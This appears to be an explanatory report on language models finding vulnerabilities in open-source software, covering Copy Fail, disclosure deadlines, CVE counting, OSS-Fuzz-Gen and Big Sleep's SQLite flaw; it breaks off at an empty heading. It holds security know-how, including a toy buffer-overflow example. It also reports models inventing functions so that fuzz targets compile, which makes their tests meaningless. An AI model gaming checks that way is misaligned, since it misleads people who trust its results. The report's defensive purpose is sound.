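# Finding vulnerabilities in open-source software with language models: flaws removed, cost, and flaws added by AI-written code

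## How software flaws are found, reported and counted

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, is open source, and so are many of the libraries that phones and browsers use to decode images or check security certificates. The people who review and release changes to a project are called its maintainers, and many are volunteers. All large programs contain mistakes, including open-source ones, and attackers can use some of these mistakes to break in.

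Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at finding these mistakes. In 2026 they find far more than people can check or repair. Programmers also use the same models to write new code, which contains mistakes of its own. Whether open-source software becomes safer therefore depends on how fast flaws are removed and how fast new ones are added. Comparing those rates requires counts, and counts in this field can be misleading. For example, a company that announces thousands of vulnerabilities may be counting suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet.

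### What makes a bug a vulnerability

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a bug is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to break a security rule, for instance to read someone else's data or run commands on someone else's machine. Whether an attacker could do this depends on who controls the program's input as well as on the code. A crash may not matter in a tool that opens only its owner's files, but the same crash may be serious in a mail server, which accepts messages from strangers.

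OpenSC, a set of open-source tools for smart cards, had a classic flaw called an out-of-bounds write. One of its functions copied a value from a settings file into a buffer, a block of memory that held 32 bytes, without checking the value's length. A longer value overwrote whatever the program stored next to the buffer. Such a mistake usually causes a crash, but in bad cases an attacker who chooses the extra bytes can take over the program.

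Temporal, an open-source system for running long multi-step jobs, had a very different flaw. Several groups of users can share one Temporal installation, each in its own compartment, but a missing permission check let users in one compartment tamper with or delete jobs in another, without damaging memory or causing a crash. Both flaws appear on the public dashboard where Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks what those models have found in open-source code.

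### Fuzzing, static analysis and manual audit

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it further, so its coverage, the part of the code it has executed, grows over time. Developers usually add a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory, because a small overflow may otherwise have no visible effect. Fuzzing with a sanitizer is good at catching bugs like the one in OpenSC. But a fuzzer tests only the code that somebody has connected to it by writing a small program called a fuzz target or harness, and it detects only misbehaviour that a machine can recognise. However long it ran on Temporal, it would not report the deletion of a stranger's job unless a developer had first written a test that forbids it.

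Static analysis examines source code without running it. Simple tools look for dangerous patterns, and better ones trace data from an outside input to a risky operation. Static analysis can examine code that rarely runs, but it produces false alarms because it is often hard to establish from the code alone that an earlier check makes a risky line safe. It also misses violations of project-specific rules unless someone encodes those rules.

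In a manual audit, a person reads the code and asks what it is supposed to do, which is how people find missing permission checks. Auditing is slow and expensive, and no expert reads more than a fraction of a codebase as large as the Linux kernel.

Language models are used to find flaws in two ways. They can write fuzz targets that people have not written, and the fuzzer then searches for flaws and provides an input that reproduces each crash it finds. A model can also search for flaws itself, as an agent. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an agent as a model that repeatedly observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a scanner or reading a file, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing the next step. According to the review, researchers use the word inconsistently,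 sometimes for a single model with tools and sometimes for a team of models.

An agent can run a fuzzer or a static analyser as one of its tools, so these methods overlap. It can also consider what the code is for, much as an auditor does, so it can find flaws like Temporal's. Because it can reason this way, it can also report a flaw without evidence such as a crash, and a well-written report may describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

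### From candidate to installed fix

In spring 2026, a Linux kernel flaw nicknamed Copy Fail went from discovery to attacks in under six weeks. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine, and it affected most versions of Linux released since 2017. The security company Theori used its AI tool, Xint Code, to scan the kernel's cryptography code in about an hour, according to Tux Machines' *Lots of Coverage About 9 Year Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

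At that point, the tool has a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. It becomes a confirmed finding once a person or an independent test has reproduced it and shown that it is real. This is part of triage, the work of reproducing reports, removing duplicates and ranking the rest before anyone writes a fix. Theori reported Copy Fail to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March. According to the timeline in UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the developers committed a fix on 1 April, the flaw received its public identifier on 22 April, and the details became public on 29 April.

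The flaw was patched "upstream", meaning in the project's own code, after nine days. This made hardly anyone safer, because most people get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages the upstream code. No distribution had shipped a fixed kernel on the day the details came out, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026). A report like this would normally also go to a mailing list that warns the distributions in advance, but Techzine reports that this one did not. By 1 May, a count of patched flaws could have included Copy Fail for a month, yet the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed it as one that attackers were using, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited ‘Copy Fail’ Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover*.

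The table sets its progress beside the totals on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | What has happened | Copy Fail (2026) | Anthropic's total, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A tool reports a suspected flaw | After about an hour's scan | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | Someone reproduces it and judges it real | By 23 March | 6,009 |
| Reported | The maintainers have the report | 23 March | 5,087 |
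| Acknowledged | A maintainer responds | By 1 April | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | The project's own code contains a fix | 1 April | 629 |
| Released | Users can get a version with the fix | No distribution by 29 April | No figure |
| Installed | Users run that version | Machine by machine | No figure |

The last column combines two routes to maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% of them real, but only 1,862 findings had then gone to maintainers by that route. The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without the firms' check and may include false alarms. The 94.2% rate may not hold for the candidates still waiting for review, because Anthropic puts the findings that look most serious first. With those cautions, about one in eight reported flaws had a fix, as did about one in sixty candidates. Some of the others lack a fix because patches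 take time to write, and some candidates will never need one.

Records of software flaws often lack the date when a fix reached users. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, calls an early part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". During this period, a fix exists but the companies that ship the code to users have not yet adopted it. Willis argues that a flaw is not fixed for users until the update is on their device. Project Zero tries to record when the first device is protected. At the start of November, its public table, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 closed reports from 2026. That date was "Unknown" for 46 of them, including all five Linux kernel flaws in the table, although the developers had fixed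 each of those five within 31 days.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day window

Theori told the kernel developers about the flaw five weeks before it told the public. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes it. Publishing immediately would help attackers before users had a defence. But if the flaw is never published, a maintainer under no pressure may leave it unfixed, and users cannot tell that they are exposed. The usual compromise is a 90-day deadline.

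From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" disclosure rule. A vendor had 90 days to produce a fix, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to update. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives two examples, in which a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77 and a fix on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, Project Zero usually published the details anyway.

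Google Project Zero has now dropped the extra month. It publishes 90 days after its report whatever the vendor has done, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is shortening its deadline faster. It keeps 90 days for anything it reports before the end of 2026, then allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

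Both changes rest on the claim that secrecy now protects users less. Keeping a flaw secret helps only until someone else finds it, and Project Zero thinks language models have made that much more likely. The models also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so a month's silence after the fix hides little. The vendors that Project Zero consulted replied that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's bugs before worse ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

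Decent evidence supports the claim about rediscovery. Google pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, and that programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. These duplicates are only indirect evidence about attackers, because they come from people who report what they find, but attackers can use many of the same tools. It is less clear that a shorter deadline is the right remedy. It would have done little about Copy Fail, where the kernel developers needed nine days to fix the flaw and the exposure came from the weeks that followed.

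### What a CVE count measures

A CVE is a public identifier, such as CVE-2026-31431 for Copy Fail, that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Many organisations can issue CVEs, including Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, also runs its own advisory database, whose identifiers begin with GHSA. Totals of these identifiers are not a complete count of flaws, though people often use them that way.

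One flaw can have several identifiers. A single finding in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, has both CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-6678 on Anthropic's dashboard, and other findings there have a CVE and a GHSA each. The dashboard's 733 identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs) therefore cover fewer than 733 flaws. Other flaws have no identifier because the maintainer shipped a fix without an advisory.

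The worldwide totals have the same problem. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives both 2026 counts and reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Part of the rise also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for old flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The same article notes that flaws in the throwaway applications people now generate with AI are never recorded in a registry. Google's threat analysts argue in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that the public data also undercount what AI has found, because large cloud providers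 routinely repair their own services without requesting a CVE.

The total number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure danger either. Google's analysts saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%; such figures depend heavily on who is watching and what they accept as proof. The trend is also disputed. In July the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase for the year, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's figures show a rise, from an average of 10.5 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled over those eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). By either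 account, exploited flaws are a tiny part of the total, and the count doesn't show which ones they are. Copy Fail was one of a great many kernel entries, because the kernel's developers give nearly every fix a CVE. The security analyst wdormann, in *so copyfail cve 2026 31431 is a thing*, thinks this is partly why the distributions overlooked it.

### New, fixed and paid for

Three questions help readers judge the headline number in each case that follows: how many of the flaws were new, how many the maintainers fixed, and what the work cost and who paid.

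A count of confirmed findings can overstate how many flaws are new. When Anthropic's outside firms confirm a finding, it counts as a true positive even if someone else had already reported the flaw. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for VulnCheck, Garrity found several entries where the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, including the Temporal permission flaw. The maintainers may have found such flaws themselves, or another searcher may have found them first. For example, the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic has since corrected some of its totals. Three of them fell in November 2026, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

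Figures on fixes usually stop at "patched upstream". They measure what maintainers have done fairly well but are a poor guide to how many users are safe.

Cost is less well documented than flaws removed or flaws added. A company can most easily state the price of running the model, but Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its whole programme, and it engages six outside firms to do it. Someone then has to read the report, write a patch and test it. In open-source projects, that person is often a volunteer whose hours are not billed to anyone.

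## OSS-Fuzz: fuzz targets written by a language model

OSS-Fuzz is a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously on Google's computers. Maintainers connect their project once, and the service reports the crashes it finds. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, and Google has published no newer total.

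OSS-Fuzz was limited by the work of writing fuzz targets, not by computing power. Whoever writes a target must know what the library expects from its callers. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz executed around 30% of a project's code on average. More fuzzing with the same targets would not reveal any crashes in the other 70%. To get more of this work done, Google offered between $1,000 and $20,000 for connecting a project, and had paid a total of $600,000 by the time SecurityWeek published *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*.

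### A toy parser and its fuzz target

The C function below reads a record made of the letter N, one byte that gives the length of a name, and the name.

```c
int parse_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[8];
    if (size < 2 || data[0] != 'N') return 0;
    size_t n = data[1];
    if (n > size - 2) return 0;   // is the input long enough?
    memcpy(name, data + 2, n);    // no check that name is long enough
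    return n > 0 && name[0] == 'A';
}
```

Its fuzz target is a tiny function that the fuzzer calls once for each input it generates. The function passes the input's bytes to the parser.

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_record(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Most random inputs fail the first check because they do not begin with N. When one does, it reaches a line that no earlier input reached, so the fuzzer keeps that input and varies its other bytes. Eventually it produces an N, the number 9 and nine more bytes. This input passes both checks, and `memcpy` writes nine bytes into a buffer that holds eight. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, then stops the program and reports a stack buffer overflow and the line where it happened.

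Real libraries need much more complex targets, which have to build objects, call functions in the right order and release memory afterwards. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a widely used compression library. If a target calls zlib's compression function, `deflate`, without first calling the function that attaches an optional header, the code that handles headers never runs. Trying different input bytes doesn't help, because the target fixes the order of the calls.

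### Handing the work to a model, step by step

Google divided the job of writing a fuzz target and acting on its results into five steps: drafting the target, fixing compile errors, fixing runtime errors, running the target for a long time and triaging the crashes, and fixing the flaws. It automated these steps over three years.

The first two steps came in August 2023. A tool called Fuzz Introspector picks a part of the project that existing targets hardly execute, and the framework builds a prompt around it. In an example from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the prompt contains the declaration and source code of a function that decodes base64 text, and code that calls it. The model then drafts a target. If the draft does not compile, the framework sends the compiler's messages back to the model and asks for a repair. One draft failed to compile because it used a data type that the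 library did not define.

At first, none of the model's drafts compiled. After several rounds of prompt revisions, coverage rose by between 1.5% and 31%, depending on the project. The best-known case was tinyxml2, a small XML parser, whose coverage rose from 38% to 69% without human help. Google estimated that matching this result would have taken a person at least a day, and that doing the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz would have taken several years. The model also wrote a target for the encryption library OpenSSL that rediscovered a flaw from 2022.

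Google released the framework, now called OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source in January 2024 (Google, 2024). By then it could write useful targets for 160 projects, but for many others it had not produced any that worked.

By November 2024 the model also handled the third and fourth steps. The framework first runs each new target briefly, because an immediate crash usually means that the target is wrong. In a target for the database engine SQLite, the model had tried to open a value in a table that did not exist. It fixed this by creating the table first. The framework then runs the target for longer. If this run produces a crash, the model receives the crash report and the relevant code, and decides whether the bug is in the project or in the target. Google was not yet confident enough in these decisions to skip human review.

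The fifth step came in July 2026, when Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach patches to its reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, writes the patches. The pipeline checks that each one compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. During the trial phase, Google engineers also read the patches. Projects that refuse AI-written code receive no patches. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches maintainers have accepted.

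### The 26 flaws of November 2024

In November 2024, Google announced that model-written targets had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. The targets had also added coverage of more than 370,000 lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects.

The most striking coverage figure in that announcement is an increase of about 7,000% in one project, from 77 covered lines to 5,434. According to Google's table on the framework's project page, the project was onednn, and its human-written targets had compiled only 210 lines of its code. Almost any new target would have produced a very large percentage increase, so this is the least informative of the announcement's coverage figures.

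The flaws are better evidence than coverage, because existing targets could not reach them. In cJSON, a library for parsing JSON, the model's target found a new flaw in a function that already had a human-written target. Coverage records which lines ran but not the state of the program when they ran, and a line may be safe in one state and unsafe in another.

Google's list of what it calls "bugs/vulnerabilities" has since grown to 30 entries. Nineteen are out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads memory beyond the end of a buffer. These can leak data or cause a crash, but they are usually less dangerous than out-of-bounds writes. Two entries were still awaiting triage by maintainers, and the list doesn't show how many of the 30 have been fixed. Only the OpenSSL entry has a CVE.

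Thirty is also only about 0.2% of the 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by May 2025, so nearly all of the service's known benefit came from targets that people wrote. The list may well be out of date, though, because the newest models on the same page are Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024.

### CVE-2024-9143

The OpenSSL flaw had probably been there for two decades. It was in low-level functions for elliptic curves, which many encryption schemes use. For one type of curve, a polynomial whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 defines the number system, or field, used for the calculations. The polynomial's constant term must be 1, because a polynomial with a constant term of 0 is divisible by *x*, and a polynomial that can be factored does not define a field. OpenSSL's functions accepted a polynomial with a constant term of 0 from the calling program, and then read or wrote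 outside an array.

Ordinary data cannot contain such a polynomial. Certificates store these curves in an encoding called X9.62, which cannot express the bad value, according to OpenSSL's advisory (2024). A fuzz target that feeds certificates to OpenSSL would therefore not trigger the flaw, however long it ran. Human reviewers probably missed it too because anyone following real inputs through the code would have found the constant term correct every time. Google believes that no existing human-written target could have found the flaw. A target that calls the low-level functions directly, however, can give them any polynomial.

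The flaw's obscurity hid it from discovery but also made it fairly harmless. OpenSSL rated its severity "Low" because it knew of no protocol that would let an attacker supply the bad polynomial, although it could not easily rule out that an unusual application might let an attacker run code. The flaw is sometimes called "moderate" because of its separate score on the CVSS severity scale, which CVEFeed's *CVE-2024-9143* lists as 4.3, or "medium". OpenSSL published a fix on 16 October 2024, thirty days after the report, but judged the flaw too minor for a special release, so most users had to wait for the next regular version.

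Google called this one of the first flaws that language models had found in critical software, alongside one in SQLite that its agent Big Sleep had found shortly before. The discovery is a fair demonstration that language models can find such flaws, but it removed little danger.

### Crashes that are the target's fault

A serious drawback of calling internal functions directly is that the fuzz target can misuse them and cause crashes that no correct program would. Suppose the toy target passed the parser a length of 100 bytes for every input. An input containing only N and the number 5 would pass both checks, and the parser would then read five bytes past the end of the input. The sanitizer would report an overflow in `parse_record`, on the same `memcpy` line that contains the real flaw, even though the target's wrong length caused this crash.

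OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to such false crashes because it concentrates on functions deep inside a program. In normal use, other code has usually checked the data before it reaches these functions. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function in LibRaw, a library for raw photographs, that expects a fully constructed image object. The model's fuzz target gave it random bytes instead, so it crashed.

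Amusuo and colleagues at Purdue University and Google measured false crashes from OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions from 336 projects. The system produced 5,080 crashes and itself classified about 70% of them as false. The team then tried two ways to reduce the false crashes.

The first works before fuzzing starts. An agent studies how the rest of the project calls a function and writes down the rules, such as which set-up function must run first. Adding these rules to the prompt raised the share of targets that followed all of them from 39% to 63%, but reduced the number of crashes by only 3–8%. Of 20 remaining crashes that the researchers examined, 12 occurred in functions the agent had never analysed.

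The second remedy comes after a crash, when another agent traces the callers of the crashing function to check whether the bad input could reach it from the program's real entry points. This agent rejected 57% to 65% of the crashes that survived the earlier triage. Together, these rates would leave about one crash in nine for a person to look at.

It is less clear how far to trust those rejections. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand and considered only half of them reliable. When they ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, it reached the same verdict every time for 68% of them. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about how people use the software. For example, a function in the FlexBuffers data format reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. The agent dismissed the crash because the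 project's own program checks the length first, but a program that skipped that check would crash on a shorter buffer. CVE-2024-9143 presents the same difficulty, since no known protocol passes OpenSSL the value that triggers the bug.

Lyu and colleagues had more success by examining the program at the moment of the crash. Their system, FuzzAgent, uses a debugger to read the contents of the objects involved, then looks up the rules that apply to them. A case from libaom, a video library, shows the benefit. A target had reserved memory for one image format and then told the encoder to expect another. The crash occurred deep inside the library and looked like a genuine overflow, and PromeFuzz, an older system, reported it as one. The mismatch is visible only in the format value and buffer sizes at the time of the crash.

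On 20 libraries, FuzzAgent reported 128 suspected bugs, of which 102 were real, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Three earlier systems had rates between 94% and 99.7% in the same test. PromeFuzz did worst, with one real bug among 316 candidates. These rates aren't directly comparable with Google's 70%, which covers all crashes, because they cover only the crashes left after filtering. The comparison comes from FuzzAgent's developers, but maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs. The developers caught 20 of the 26 false alarms themselves. They reported the other six upstream and removed them from the count only after maintainers responded.

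That last number would be a nuisance at a larger scale. Maintainers already receive so many invalid reports that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting vulnerability reports under the reward programme for its own open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

A bad target can also compile and run without testing the library. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, found that models sometimes get a target to compile by inventing functions. More than 10 of the 56 targets in one of their samples contained invented functions. If the model has written its own version of the function under test, the fuzzer tests that version, and days of fuzzing without a crash are no evidence that the library is safe. Yang and colleagues added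 a check for invented functions and better handling of build errors. Their improved system produced a working target within three tries for 87% of C functions and 81% of C++ functions, and found 15 new vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

### From fixed pipelines to a campaign built in a day

Yang and colleagues also compared pipelines with fixed steps, like Google's, with Sherpa, a system that left the whole job to an agent. Sherpa produced working targets for only 9 of 85 functions, far fewer than the fixed pipelines, and often reused an old target or got stuck on build errors. In late 2025, the evidence favoured giving the model a narrow task inside a carefully engineered process.

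Stronger models have weakened that conclusion. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits gave an OpenAI model the zlib source code and asked it to find a particular class of dangerous bug. The model set up a fuzzing campaign without being told to, on the grounds that so many people had already reviewed zlib that reading the code again would be a poor use of its budget.

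Over several hours, the model compiled zlib with two sanitizers and turned the project's existing tests for unusual cases into starting inputs. It wrote fuzz targets for a dozen entry points, including some in lesser-known tools that ship with the library. It also compiled zlib with different options enabled, because the default build omits some code. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to do this work.

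OSS-Fuzz was already testing zlib with a target that passes random data to the functions for reading and writing compressed files. The model's most successful target instead put those functions into valid states that occur only when the operating system cannot accept data as fast as the program sends it. Random file contents would never produce these states, just as random certificates would never have produced OpenSSL's bad polynomial.

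Early on, the model also triggered a real crash that required the calling program to set up a very unlikely state, so it recorded the crash as unreachable and moved on. Trail of Bits credits this decision partly to the strict definition of a reportable finding that it had included in the goal, and warns that without such a definition an agent will produce "mountains of noise".

Trail of Bits reports "multiple findings" from the campaign but is withholding their number and details until zlib's maintainers have released fixes. The company is not a neutral judge of the model, because it runs the work jointly with OpenAI under a programme called Patch the Planet. Across the whole programme, which also uses methods other than fuzzing, Trail of Bits counts 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and 472 patches that maintainers have accepted.

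### What a target costs

Google did not publish the cost of finding the 26 flaws, and Trail of Bits gives no price for the day it spent on zlib. The best figures for OSS-Fuzz-Gen come from Amusuo and colleagues, who estimated the model fees at $0.94 for each attempt at writing a target. The system made ten attempts per function, so the fees come to about $9.40 per function and $43.50 per project, or $14,616 for all 336 projects. These figures exclude the cost of cloud computing. Amusuo and colleagues note that running the finished targets continuously costs far more than writing them.

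FuzzAgent was cheaper still, at an average of $3.17 in model fees per library for a 24-hour run, compared with about $10 for OSS-Fuzz-Gen in the same experiment. It saved more in human work, because it needed no manual preparation, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen needed about five hours for each new library and PromeFuzz needed twelve. At $70 an hour, the rate Amusuo and colleagues assume for a junior Google engineer, five hours cost $350, many times the model fee.

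FuzzAgent cost roughly $3 for each of the 102 real bugs it found, based on an estimate of about $317 for five runs on each of 20 libraries. That estimate excludes the large server used for the experiment and the time people spent checking the 128 candidates. The 102 bugs were of every kind, and only four had CVEs. All four were in libaom, whose developers have fixed them.

Google still invests in fuzzing now that agents can search code directly, partly because fuzzing is cheap to run. Kilian and Ingram argue that most projects could not afford to have the strongest models scan a large codebase continuously. The two methods also find different flaws. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer with Big Sleep on Chrome's JavaScript engine and found that each caught many vulnerabilities that the other missed.

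## Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Big Sleep, Google's agent, looks for flaws by reading and testing code, without a fuzzer. Its best-known finds are two flaws in SQLite, an open-source database engine that developers build into phones, browsers and many other products. Google published a detailed account of the first, which Big Sleep found in October 2024. It has disclosed much less about the second, which it says attackers were preparing to use in 2025.

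### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, a framework that Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) were partly responding to researchers at Meta, who had reported very low scores for language models on their benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand attributed the low scores to the test's design. The model was given the whole source file of a small program and had to produce a single string that would crash the program. It could not write out its reasoning or try an input to see what happened, both of which people do constantly when they look for flaws.

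Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function or variable and every reference to it. A Python interpreter does exact calculations and generates complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program on a chosen input, pauses at chosen lines and shows the values there. Project Zero compiled the program with AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors. The model uses the fourth tool, the reporter, to report success or end the attempt, and a separate component checks that the program crashes.

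With these tools, the model repeatedly reads code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, runs a test and revises the hypothesis. In the toy parser of the previous section, it might see that `name` holds eight bytes, notice that nothing checks the record's length against that limit, and use Python to build a record with a nine-byte name. If the sanitizer reported an overflow, the model would be finished. If not, it could use the debugger to find which check had rejected the input.

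Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several hypotheses in one run, but this was very inefficient, so they started many independent runs instead. The automatic crash check makes this practical, because nobody has to read through the failed runs. The check also limits the method to flaws that cause a crash, which rules out flaws like Temporal's.

Google's headline result was an improvement of up to 20 times on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, from 0.05 to 1.00, where 1.00 means that the model solved every problem. The lower score came from a single attempt and the higher one from the best of several. The table uses scores from Glazunov and Brand to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts.

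| Test and model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Advanced memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

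On the buffer overflow tests, the tools greatly improved scores even in one attempt. On the harder tests, a single attempt with the tools was slightly better than one without for GPT-4 Turbo and slightly worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Extra attempts kept finding solutions with the tools but soon stopped helping without them. Google announced a top score of 0.76 on the harder tests, but many of those programs had an easy crash that the benchmark's designers had not intended. The table gives the scores after Glazunov and Brand removed that crash.

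They did not think Naptime was ready for real work. Every program in the benchmark was small and contained a flaw, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program. In a large codebase, much of the difficulty is deciding where to look and working out what an attacker could control.

### A stray −1 in SQLite

Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then developed Naptime into Big Sleep. They made it easier to decide where to look by using variant analysis, which starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and searches for similar ones. The agent can then test a specific theory, that the same kind of mistake probably exists somewhere else. According to Project Zero, a key reason for the project was that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that already had patches.

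The Big Sleep team chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had found a milder bug there earlier in 2024. The Big Sleep team collected recent commits (changes to SQLite's code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developers' message and the changed lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the commit might have left unfixed. This was a loose form of variant analysis, since the commits did not have to be security fixes.

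The flaw was in the code for `generate_series`, which lets a query treat a run of numbers, such as 1 to 10, as a table. Before SQLite runs a query on such a table, it passes the table's code a list of the query's conditions, each with the number of the column it applies to. The function `seriesBestIndex` handles conditions on columns 1, 2 and 3 by subtracting 1 from the column number and using the result as a position in an array.

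SQLite also uses a special column number, −1, for a condition on a row's built-in identifier, the ROWID. `seriesBestIndex` did not handle this value. It subtracted 1 as usual, got −2, and wrote to memory before the start of the array. This is called a stack buffer underflow, because the array was on the stack, the memory where a function keeps its temporary values. In Project Zero's tests, the write damaged a stored memory address that the program then used, so an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw.

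SQLite's developers had written an assertion, a line that stops the program if the position is not between 0 and 2. Release builds leave assertions out, so this one would not have protected users. The agent used a debug build, where the assertion was active, so the mistake caused an immediate crash.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and began with a large commit about conditions shared between the branches of an OR. The agent guessed that SQLite might still mishandle such conditions and picked two functions to examine. After reading more code, it adapted a test from the commit and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent read the error message, looked for built-in tables of the same kind and chose `generate_series`. A few steps later, it had a query that reached one of the functions it suspected. That function called `seriesBestIndex`,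 where the program crashed.

Before the crash, the agent had only a vague idea of the bug it was looking for, and the one it hit was in a different function. After the crash, it worked back from the failed assertion, listed the table's column numbers, identified the ROWID's column number, −1, as the cause and wrote a one-line query that triggered the crash directly. Google Project Zero notes that human researchers often find bugs in a similarly indirect way, and considers the agent's final summary almost ready to send to the developers.

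The model's existing knowledge of SQLite also helped. It often chose `generate_series` without first checking which tables were available, and the team admitted that it seemed to know SQLite better than they did. SQLite is one of the most widely used and discussed open-source programs, so the model would probably have known less about an obscure one.

Project Zero reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. No official release had contained it, so ordinary users were never exposed. The developers usually fix bugs within hours, according to SQLite's page on CVEs. The table of CVEs on that page has no entry for the flaw, so a count of CVEs would probably miss Big Sleep's first success.

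Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The qualifiers matter because other AI tools had already found other types of flaw, as Google acknowledged in ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Team Atlanta's SQLite bug was a null-pointer dereference, which usually only crashes the program.

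### 150 hours of fuzzing

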